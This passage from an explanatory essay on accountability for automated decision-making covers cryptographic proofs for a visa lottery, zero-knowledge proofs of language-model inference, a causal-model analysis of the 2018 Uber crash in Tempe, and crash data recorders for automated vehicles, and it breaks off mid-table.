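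She also could not tell whether the published program was the one that chose the winners. Many American jurisdictions require certified voting software, but officials have often installed uncertified updates to get new features or repairs. Some machine-learning systems also revise their rule after every decision, so any published version is already out of date.

Reading code is also an unreliable way to find mistakes. Heartbleed, a flaw that endangered most internet users, was a common type of programming error, yet it went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could inspect.

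Some information has to stay secret. If a tax authority publishes the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats will avoid them. The State Department could publish lottery entries under anonymous numbers, but it could still assign the winning numbers to its favourites afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because cryptography can show that an organisation followed a rule without revealing the rule.

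The faulty 2011 program is an imperfect example for this argument. It used no random numbers, so anyone with the code and the stored entries could have reproduced its results. A competent programmer who read the code would probably have seen that it never shuffled the entries. The argument is much stronger for suspicions of favouritism, which reading the code could not have settled.

Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of black-box auditing, in which a reviewer feeds a system different inputs and compares the outputs without looking inside. A reviewer can try only a small share of the possible inputs, so a lottery program could treat a million test entries fairly and still contain an instruction to put one particular person first. When a reviewer does find a difference, she may not learn its cause. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of online advertising in which changing a user's gender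 changed the advertisements for well-paid jobs, but the researchers could not determine why.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. But programmers can prove a great deal about a particular program if they write it with the proof in mind. This is why Kroll and colleagues want designers to plan for accountability from the start.

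### Four tools

The first tool is software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Airbus has used it for aircraft software. A specification for the lottery might require that, for any list of entries, the program return each entry exactly once in some order. A program that left the entries in their original order would satisfy this, so the specification must also define how a random number determines the order. Verification can't detect an incomplete or unlawful specification.

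A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It fixes the contents of a document without showing them to anyone. One common method uses a hash function, H, like those in PeerReview's logs:

c = H(m ‖ r)

Here *m* is the document and *r* is a long random number called the opening key. The Department publishes *c* and later reveals *m* and *r*, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*, and binding if nobody can find a different document and key that give the same *c*. The random number is necessary because many secrets are easy to guess. Without it, someone could find an applicant's date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century.

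The Department could still seal a meaningless file or refuse to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the worst, as American courts can when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

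For an automated decision, an organisation publishes three commitments: *A* to its rule, *B* to the inputs and *C* to the outcome. It then proves that it knows a rule *f*, inputs *x*, an outcome *y* and three opening keys such that:

A = H(f ‖ r₁), B = H(x ‖ r₂), C = H(y ‖ r₃) and y = f(x)

An organisation can always produce a convincing proof of a true statement, but has almost no chance of producing one for a false statement. The person checking the proof learns nothing about *f*, *x* or *y* beyond the statement itself. Many modern systems replace the man's random swaps with numbers calculated by hashing the prover's own messages, so the organisation can publish a single proof that anyone can check at any time.

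The remaining tool is a fair source of randomness. The program takes one random number, the seed, and calculates everything else from it by a fixed formula, so the same seed always gives the same winners. Someone still has to choose the seed honestly. An employee of the association that ran Hot Lotto, an American lottery, was convicted after installing software on the number-drawing machine and using what he learned to buy winning tickets. Physical draws can also be unfair. An official can chill some of the balls and pick them out by touch, and the 1969 draw for the US military draft favoured some birth months over others.

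Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining numbers from several sources. Anyone who sees the other numbers before contributing the last one can choose the result. The Department can avoid suspicion of doing this by committing to its own number before anyone draws the others.

### A draw with five applicants

In the redesigned lottery, the Department publishes a commitment to its software long before the draw, and another to the complete list of entries. It obtains part of the seed from a public ceremony or from independent organisations. It publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software produced them from the committed entries. An auditor can later open the commitments and check whether the software follows the statute.

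Suppose five people apply for two places. Each has an entry number, and the rule has two steps:

1. Add the Department's number to the publicly drawn number, divide by 101, and keep the remainder as the seed.
2. Multiply the seed by each entry number, divide by 101, and keep the remainder as that person's score. The two lowest scores win.

This arithmetic is far too simple to be secure, and a real lottery would use a hash function instead.

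Before the draw, the Department publishes commitments to the program, the list of five entries and its own number, 38. Each applicant receives a receipt showing that their entry is on the sealed list. If the Department arranges the list as a Merkle tree, the structure used in Certificate Transparency, an applicant can check the receipt with about 24 hashes, even with 15 million entries.

At a public ceremony, someone from outside the Department draws the number 45. The Department then opens its own envelope and reveals 38, so the seed is 83.

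| Applicant | Entry number | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 87 | Not selected |
| Bashir | 27 | 19 | Selected |
| Chen | 35 | 77 | Not selected |
| Dina | 58 | 67 | Selected |
| Emeka | 74 | 82 | Not selected |

The Department tells each applicant their result and publishes a cut-off score of 70, with a proof that exactly two entries on the sealed list score below 70 and that the program selected those two. Chen can multiply 83 by 35, divide by 101 and take the remainder to get his score, 77. That is above the cut-off, so he can confirm that he lost without learning who else entered.

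Suppose an official wants Emeka to win. If he gives Emeka Dina's place, he cannot produce a valid proof, and Dina can use her receipt to show that she scored 67. He could try replacing the Department's 38 with 41, which would make the seed 86 and give Emeka a score of 1, but 41 will not open the envelope. He could reverse the rule so that the highest scores win, which would select Ana and Emeka, but the program is sealed too. He might claim to have lost the opening key and ask for another draw. The mathematics does not prevent this, but everyone would see the request and he would have to explain it.

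Fraud is more likely to succeed before anyone seals the list. The official could enter ten invented people and plan to give Emeka the place if one of them wins. The program would then run correctly on a false list, so the proof would be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that such entries are harder to exclude, and point to research on secure electronic voting for methods. An auditor could also open the list in confidence and check a sample of entries against real people. If the official instead removes a genuine applicant, she can discover this only by checking her receipt.

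### Lawful rules and vague laws

These techniques prove that the Department fixed one rule in advance and applied it to every entry on the list, but not that the rule is lawful or fair, as Kroll and colleagues state. The Department could have sealed the faulty 2011 program and produced a valid proof of its results. Every applicant would have got the same first-come, first-served rule, although the regulations required a random order. Applicants could have detected the error by calculating their own scores, because the lawful rule was public. If the rule had been secret, they would have had to depend on an auditor. Robodebt would also have passed much of the test, since it applied one averaging formula to hundreds of thousands of people.

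Kroll and colleagues reply that courts and auditors need this evidence before they can do anything more ambitious. If nobody can establish which rule a computer applied, there is little point in arguing whether that rule was fair. The tools are meant to support later review, not replace it.

The same methods can prove some facts about a rule's substance. A lender could show that its secret formula would have given an applicant the same credit score if she had been a man. But a formula can pass this test and still disadvantage women, for instance by relying on how long people stay in their jobs, since some women leave to have children. Policymakers have to decide what counts as discrimination before anyone can prove that a formula doesn't discriminate.

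Laws are often vague, sometimes deliberately, and officials and judges decide what they mean in particular cases. A programmer has to choose an exact meaning to write the program. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers that ambiguity is less useful when computers carry out the law. They do not want precise rules to replace every broad legal standard, and they think questions of fairness should always remain open to later review.

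The lottery is an easy case because "random order" is already fairly precise. With a vaguer phrase, such as "fit and proper person", a commitment can make an agency choose an interpretation before it knows who will benefit, but it cannot establish which interpretation is right.

### Secret surveillance orders

*AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies similar tools to court orders for electronic surveillance. Courts often keep these orders secret so that suspects don't discover them, but the secrecy also prevents the public from judging how the authorities use their powers. One judge proposed releasing a cover sheet with a few details of each case.

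Under the cryptographic design, judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they have behaved consistently. They also publish statistics on surveillance, using multi-party computation to calculate totals without showing one another their individual figures. The courts can adjust how much information each proof releases.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to secret rules. Citizens could verify that officials followed a rule without knowing what it allowed. This would be weak accountability unless a court that could read the rule also reviewed it.

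### Proofs for machine learning

Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they leave a full technical analysis of the redesigned lottery out of the article. The computing resources needed depend heavily on how much computation a proof has to cover. A lottery mainly hashes and sorts its entries, whereas a large language model performs billions of calculations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

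Researchers have nevertheless applied zero-knowledge proofs to such models. A company commits to the model's weights, the numbers the model learned from data, and proves that a particular answer was computed with them. Qu, Sun and colleagues give one reason for this in *zkGPT*, which is that providers may secretly substitute a smaller model to save money.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives the figures below for zkCNN and zkLLM, and Solberg (2026) gives the others in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

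| System | Model and number of parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG-16, an image classifier, 15 million | 88.3 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | A language model, 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, an early language model, over 100 million | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor |
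| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor |

As recently as November 2025, *DiFR* called such proofs impractical and repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token. Sable instead uses one proof for the whole reply, which covers the choice of each token and the decision to stop.

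FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a much larger model, although that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could protect consumers from secret substitutions and help verify compliance with limits on AI development. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, but it keeps the model's weights secret. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he intends it for models whose weights are already public.

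The proofs are still slow to produce and large. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and the resulting file for a 4,096-token answer is about 135 megabytes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the ordinary processing time. A bank might accept this overhead for a disputed loan decision but hardly for every customer query.

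Both systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary models varies with the hardware and workload. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If a company serves the original model but proves the whole-number version, the proof may not match the answer the customer received.

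Song proposes leaving the model unchanged and checking a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. This detects wholesale substitution, but under the default settings a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass.

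## The 2018 Uber crash: finding who is answerable with a causal model

Cryptographic proofs can show that a computer followed its program, but an automated car can kill someone while its program runs as designed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated car. Uber employed a driver to sit at the wheel and watch the road, and had switched off the car's emergency brake. Kacianka and Pretschner, the Munich software engineers, later used the crash to test a method for identifying which people and companies behind a machine should answer for what it does.

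### What the records showed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

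| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Treated her as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
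| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks.

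Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system neither braked hard nor warned the driver. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a set braking limit, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without trying to soften the impact. The system reported no faults during the trip.

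Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

That left the driver, Rafaela Vasquez. A camera inside the car showed that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. An account in her name was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers noted unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB calculated that an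 attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the collision.

The NTSB also examined why nobody had noticed what Vasquez was doing. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to the driver. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had reason to worry, because the videos it did check between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 drivers breaking its phone ban.

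The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision, and its failure to address "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

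### What happened to the driver and the company

Uber had to answer the NTSB's questions, but the NTSB cannot punish anyone, and by law nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so the decision whether to prosecute went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County (Polk, 2019). In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The NTSB did not adopt its final report, which included its findings on Uber's supervision, until that November.

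Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer replied that everybody involved shared responsibility, including Uber, the state and Herzberg, 12News reported.

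The NTSB acted as a forum in Bovens's sense when it questioned Uber and published a severe judgement. But the prosecutor, who could have sought a criminal penalty, had already closed the case against the company.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* before the courts reached it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

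One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the operators relied on misleading instruments. Elish observes that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the designer's. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges.

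The comparison between Vasquez and the operators at Three Mile Island is only partly convincing. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on someone with limited control over the system. The operators could not see what was wrong, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg and could have stopped the car. Elish wrote before the final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet or her phone.

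Even so, people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, as both Elish and the NTSB emphasise, and Uber designed its safety measures to rely on a person doing this. The case fits a narrower version of Elish's claim. Vasquez was at fault, but hers was the only criminal conviction for a crash that several of Uber's decisions had contributed to.

### Structural causal models

Arguments over the crash were often about what would have happened under different conditions. Kacianka and Pretschner recall that Volvo said its brake would have prevented the collision if Uber had not turned it off, and that Velodyne, which made the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), said its device could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. A structural causal model can make such claims precise. It consists of variables, some of which take their values from outside the model,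 and equations that determine the rest from other variables.

For example, if a model holds that texting causes distraction and distraction causes accidents, its diagram would have an arrow from texting to distraction and another from distraction to accidents. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. If no arrow runs directly from texting to accidents, the model implies that a texting driver who somehow remained fully attentive would be no more likely to crash than an equally attentive driver who wasn't texting.

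Such a model can predict the effects of a design before anyone builds it. After an accident, investigators can enter the logged values and look for the *actual cause*, meaning what caused this particular event. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

Kacianka and Pretschner show how this test can fail. Alice is texting as she drives into a junction, and Bob runs a red light. They collide. Suppose that either mistake would have been enough:

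Crash = Alice texts *or* Bob runs the light

If Alice had put her phone away, Bob would still have caused the crash, so her texting fails the but-for test. Bob's mistake fails for the same reason. The test therefore implies that neither driver caused the crash, even though both contributed to it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. In its early versions, an investigator can test Alice's texting by imagining that Bob stopped at the light. Her texting would then determine whether the cars collided, so it counts as a cause, and so does Bob's mistake. A version that Halpern published in 2015 restricts which situations an investigator can imagine. Under that version, the two mistakes together are the cause, and each is part of it, because undoing both would have prevented the crash but undoing either alone would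 not.

### Drawing accountability as a pattern

Kacianka and Pretschner treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because machines, cats and earthquakes can be causes just as people can. They draw each definition of accountability as a small causal diagram and check whether a system's model contains the same pattern.

In the diagram of Lindberg's definition, an agent's action affects an outcome, usually through an intermediate step, as when a driver turns a power-assisted steering wheel and the machinery turns the car's wheels. Another arrow runs from the agent to the principal, who receives the account. No arrows start from the principal, because the principal asks questions and imposes penalties outside the technical system.

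Bovens's definition produces the same diagram, with a forum in place of the principal. The diagram can show that information about the agent's conduct reaches somebody, but not what that person may do with it, so it cannot show how the two definitions differ on consequences.

Many companies divide up work with a simpler scheme called RACI, which identifies the people *responsible* for carrying out a task, the one person *accountable* for it, the people who must be *consulted* beforehand, and the people who are *informed* afterwards. The RACI diagram needs more variables, including the outcome of the consultation and an accountable person who instructs the responsible one. It has no separate forum.

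Kacianka and Pretschner conclude that their model of the car cannot satisfy RACI, partly because a car has no time for discussion before it brakes. That is true of the last few seconds. But long before the drive, people at Uber had decided to disable the brake and do without a second person in the car, and RACI would suit those decisions well. A chart naming one person as accountable for each decision would have given investigators someone to question.

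In an earlier paper, Kacianka and Pretschner adapted RACI to machines. In their version, a machine can be "responsible" for an outcome in the sense of having caused it, but the accountable party must be a person or institution that knows what the machine is doing and can change it. Uber meets this condition more clearly than Vasquez. She could take control of the car at any time, but the system first warned her of the predicted collision only 0.2 seconds before impact.

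### Three designs for the car

The 2021 paper turns these patterns into a design method with four steps:

1. Choose the event for which somebody should be accountable.
2. Identify the people and organisations that could be accountable for it.
3. Choose a definition of accountability.
4. Check whether the model contains that definition's pattern for them, and if it doesn't, change the design.

Kacianka and Pretschner say that the steps come from experience and may not be the best approach. In their example the event is a collision with a pedestrian, and the candidates are Uber, Volvo and the safety driver. Every variable is either true or false:

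- *U*: Uber influences the software or the emergency brake.
- *V*: Volvo has enabled the emergency brake.
- *D*: the driver tries to change the car's path.
- *S*: Uber's software tries to change the car's path.
- *E*: the emergency brake tries to change the car's path.
- *T*: the car takes evasive action.
- *P*: the car hits the pedestrian.

They compare three ways of controlling the car:

| Design | Software | Evasive action |
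|---|---|---|
| The driver can take over at any time | S = U | T = S or E or D |
| The driver's commands pass through the software | S = U or D | T = S or E |
| The driver has no control | S = U | T = S or E |

The test car had the first design, in which several causal chains lead to a collision. Uber acts through the software or the brake, Volvo acts through the brake, and the driver acts directly. Any of them could have changed the car's path, so it is unclear who should answer for a collision that none of them prevented. The second design has a similar problem, since Uber and the driver both act through the software. In the third design, the driver has no influence, so nobody can hold her accountable. Kacianka and Pretschner also rule out Volvo because Uber can disable Volvo's brake, which leaves only Uber.

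They find the third design attractive for this reason, but observe that companies may prefer to keep a human involved because the manufacturer is then not clearly accountable for the system's mistakes. This would make the moral crumple zone a commercial advantage. But a design that makes blame easy to assign is not necessarily safer. With the software Uber was using in 2018, a car without driver controls would have hit Herzberg even if an attentive person had been sitting in it.

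### A flaw in the equations, and a repair

The rest of the model for the first design is short:

E = V, unless Uber disables the brake (U is true), in which case E is false

S = U

T = S or E or D

P = not T

Kacianka and Pretschner set *U*, *V* and *D* to false, meaning that the software, the brake and the driver all do nothing, and the car hits the pedestrian. If they change *U* to true, the software takes evasive action and the car misses her, so Uber is a cause of the collision.

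But setting *V* to false means that Volvo had not enabled its brake, when in fact Volvo supplied a working brake and Uber turned it off. If *V* is true, the model cannot produce a collision, whatever Uber does. When *U* is false, Uber leaves the brake on and it stops the car. When *U* is true, Uber disables the brake, but its software then avoids the pedestrian. The values that Kacianka and Pretschner chose also make Volvo a cause, because changing *V* to true would prevent the collision. This contradicts their conclusion that they can rule Volvo out.

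The trouble is that *U* stands for two different things Uber might do. The following correction is not in their paper. It replaces *U* with *A*, which is true if Uber's software takes evasive action, and *B*, which is true if Uber disables Volvo's brake:

E = V and not B

S = A

T = S or E or D

P = not T

In Tempe, the software did not evade Herzberg (A = 0), Uber had disabled the brake (B = 1), Volvo had supplied the brake in working order (V = 1), and the driver did not act in time (D = 0). With these values, the model produces the collision, and an investigator can then change them one at a time.

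| Situation | A | B | V | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Collision |
| The software takes evasive action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No collision |
| Uber leaves the brake on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No collision |
| Volvo supplies no working brake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Collision |
| The driver acts in time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No collision |

The software's failure, Uber's decision about the brake and the driver's inattention were all causes, and two of the three lead back to Uber. Volvo's supply of a working brake was not a cause.

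The result for *B* assumes that the brake would have worked. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the brake's upper limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. In a physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The brake would therefore probably have saved Herzberg.

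Uber could also have left Volvo's braking system on. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a way to prioritise the two systems' braking commands, so that both could run together.

The repaired model does not rank the causes. In 2004 Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a "degree of responsibility" for each cause. It is 1 if changing that cause alone would have prevented the harm, and falls as more changes are needed. Alice and Bob would each score a half. In the Tempe model, *A*, *B* and *D* all score 1, so this measure does not rank them either.

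It also treats the driver's inattention as an external factor. The NTSB attributed it partly to Uber, which had removed the second person from the car and rarely checked the videos. If an investigator adds an arrow from Uber's supervision to the driver's behaviour, Uber may also be a cause of the failure for which the court sentenced Vasquez. RACI's diagram has a similar arrow, from the accountable person to the one who does the task.

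Causing harm is an offence only if somebody has broken a standard. Kacianka and Pretschner call a party responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened had that party behaved "normally". Arizona law set a fairly clear standard of normal behaviour for Vasquez, since it forbids drivers to watch television images. Neither the state nor the federal government had comparable rules for Uber's software or its supervision of test drivers. This difference may help explain why prosecutors charged only the driver.

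### Deciding what not to log

A causal model can also help engineers decide what to record. If a variable has no influence on the outcome, they can justify leaving it out of the log, which saves storage and protects privacy. Kacianka and Pretschner give skin colour and religion as examples of data that a company need not keep if it can show they have no effect.

Some variables matter only because ignoring them would distort a comparison. Suppose engineers want to know how well the software avoids obstacles in the third design, where the driver has no control. If Uber turns off Volvo's brake on the cars with its newest software, those cars may crash more often because they lack the brake, even if the software is better. The engineers can avoid blaming the software for those crashes by comparing only cars with the same brake setting, or only cars for which Uber made the same decisions. Pearl's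 "back-door criterion" shows that recording either Uber's decision or the brake's behaviour is enough.

This holds only for the original question. An investigator asking whether Uber or Volvo was answerable for the car's failure to brake would need both records. In Tempe, the Volvo module that normally recorded when its safety systems activated held no data on them because they were off. The NTSB had to learn from the companies why the systems were off.

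### Who draws the model

Pöchhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, raise the more basic difficulty that somebody has to draw the model. The chain of causes could begin with the driver, the software's classification error or the engineers who built the system. People who take "autonomous" literally will probably prefer a model in which the driver has no influence and the company is answerable. Insurers and manufacturers would probably prefer one that includes the driver. Pöchhacker and Kacianka consider both models valid simplifications and want the affected groups to agree on one before relying on its results.

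They concede too much here, because some of these disagreements are factual. About nineteen minutes before the crash, Uber's system signalled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took manual control three seconds later. So a model in which the driver could not influence the car is false for this car, no matter how many people find it intuitive.

Other choices are harder to settle. Pöchhacker and Kacianka mention a variant in which the car brakes automatically only if the software and the emergency brake agree:

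T = (S and E) or D

If "and" replaces "or" in one equation, then with the Tempe values, neither fixing the software alone nor leaving the brake on alone would have prevented the collision. Only the driver could have prevented it by herself, so the but-for test makes her the sole cause, and the change creates a moral crumple zone. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a fairer answer because it also counts Uber's two failures together as a cause, as it does with Alice and Bob. Volvo's simulation, in which the brake acted without Uber's software, supports the original "or", but a court would need to know which equation described the car before trusting either result.

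What the model includes matters just as much. Herzberg appears in it only as the person the car hits. If it included her decision to cross, changing that decision would also prevent the collision. Changing the median might prevent it too. The city had laid decorative brick there that looked like a path, alongside signs telling pedestrians not to cross. It replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

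True-or-false variables also lose a lot of information, and Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that most real causal models would need variables with more than two values. Their variable *P* would treat a bump at 8 mph and the actual impact at 39 mph as the same event, although Herzberg might well have survived the first. *A* is false both when the software never detects a pedestrian and when it detects her for 5.6 seconds but pauses for one of those seconds. The model does not represent time, so it cannot show that an earlier warning might have made the driver look up.

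Later research has tried to measure what these models leave out. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions*, Ashwin George and colleagues (2023) calculate how much one road user's move reduces the number of safe moves open to another, compared with a normal move. By this measure, a driver who swerves in front of a cyclist and leaves her only one way to avoid a crash bears more causal responsibility than one who leaves her several. The measure allows for degrees of responsibility, but George and colleagues tested it on simulated agents moving around a grid, not on real crashes.

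In *What's My Role?*, Philippa Ryan and colleagues (2024) return to the Tempe crash. They separate causal responsibility from legal and moral responsibility and from the duties that come with a role, and map who held which duties before the crash. The map includes the supervisors and managers missing from the equations, and gives a forum a list of people to question, whether or not anyone can calculate their share of the blame.

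## Data recorders in automated vehicles: the Cruise and Tesla cases

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, built to survive a crash, that stores readings such as speed, altitude and control positions. A separate device records cockpit sound. After an accident, an independent body such as the NTSB takes charge of both, asks the airline and the manufacturer for technical help, and publishes its findings. Under international rules, the only purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Cars have had recorders for decades, but the arrangements for who reads them are less settled. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it worked largely from data that Uber had logged for its own use.

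### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which they called an "ethical black box". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that a robot collects data from its sensors, makes a decision, and sends commands to its motors. The box would record all three with the date and time, so that an investigator could tell whether a robot failed to detect a person or detected the person and then made a bad decision. Its storage would be limited, so new data would overwrite the oldest. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds.

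*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the state of the robot's "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the governor applies a short list of written rules, but much less so if a neural network makes the decision, because its internal values would mean little to a reader. The paper leaves open what data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

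The idea has since developed slowly. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Under the draft, the box can be a separate device or software, and investigators can use it for near misses as well as accidents.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) then held a trial investigation, one of a series, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that one of them wore on the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their testimony with the box's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Staged accidents can show whether the procedure is workable, but they are a weak test of whether the recorder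 would capture what matters in a real accident, because the team that designed the recorder also planned the staged accident.

### Two recorders in one car

Regulators have gone further with cars, and they distinguish two devices. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, whether the driver was braking, and whether the occupants wore seat belts. All new cars in the European Union must have one. American law does not require them, but most manufacturers fit them. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule lengthening the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20.

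These recorders were meant for research into crashes and injuries. The text of UN Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Whoever downloads the data therefore has to document which car it came from and when.

The other device is the data storage system for automated driving, which records whether the software or a person was in control, and when that changed. It first became compulsory under *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also apply. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help, originally at up to 60 km/h. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

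If the software needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. If she does not respond, it carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, usually by slowing to a stop. The recorder must store these events:

| Event | Reasons the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| The system switches on | None |
| The system switches off | The driver pressed the off switch, or overrode the system by steering, accelerating or braking |
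| Transition demand | They include a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event such as roadworks, an unavailable or absent driver, and a system failure |
| Emergency manoeuvre | None, but the recorder stores both the start and the end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | None |
| Collision | None |
| Severe failure | Whether it affected the automated system or the vehicle |

Each entry has a date, a time to the second, and a code for the software version. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering.

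The driver cannot switch the system on unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during the journey, the car must prompt her to take over. The rule therefore treats a failure to record as a fault when it happens, not only when someone looks for the data after a crash.

### A handover record

Suppose a woman is travelling along a motorway at 60 km/h with the automated system on. A load falls from a lorry ahead, and her car hits another in the next lane. The recorder contains four entries:

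| Time | Event | Reason |
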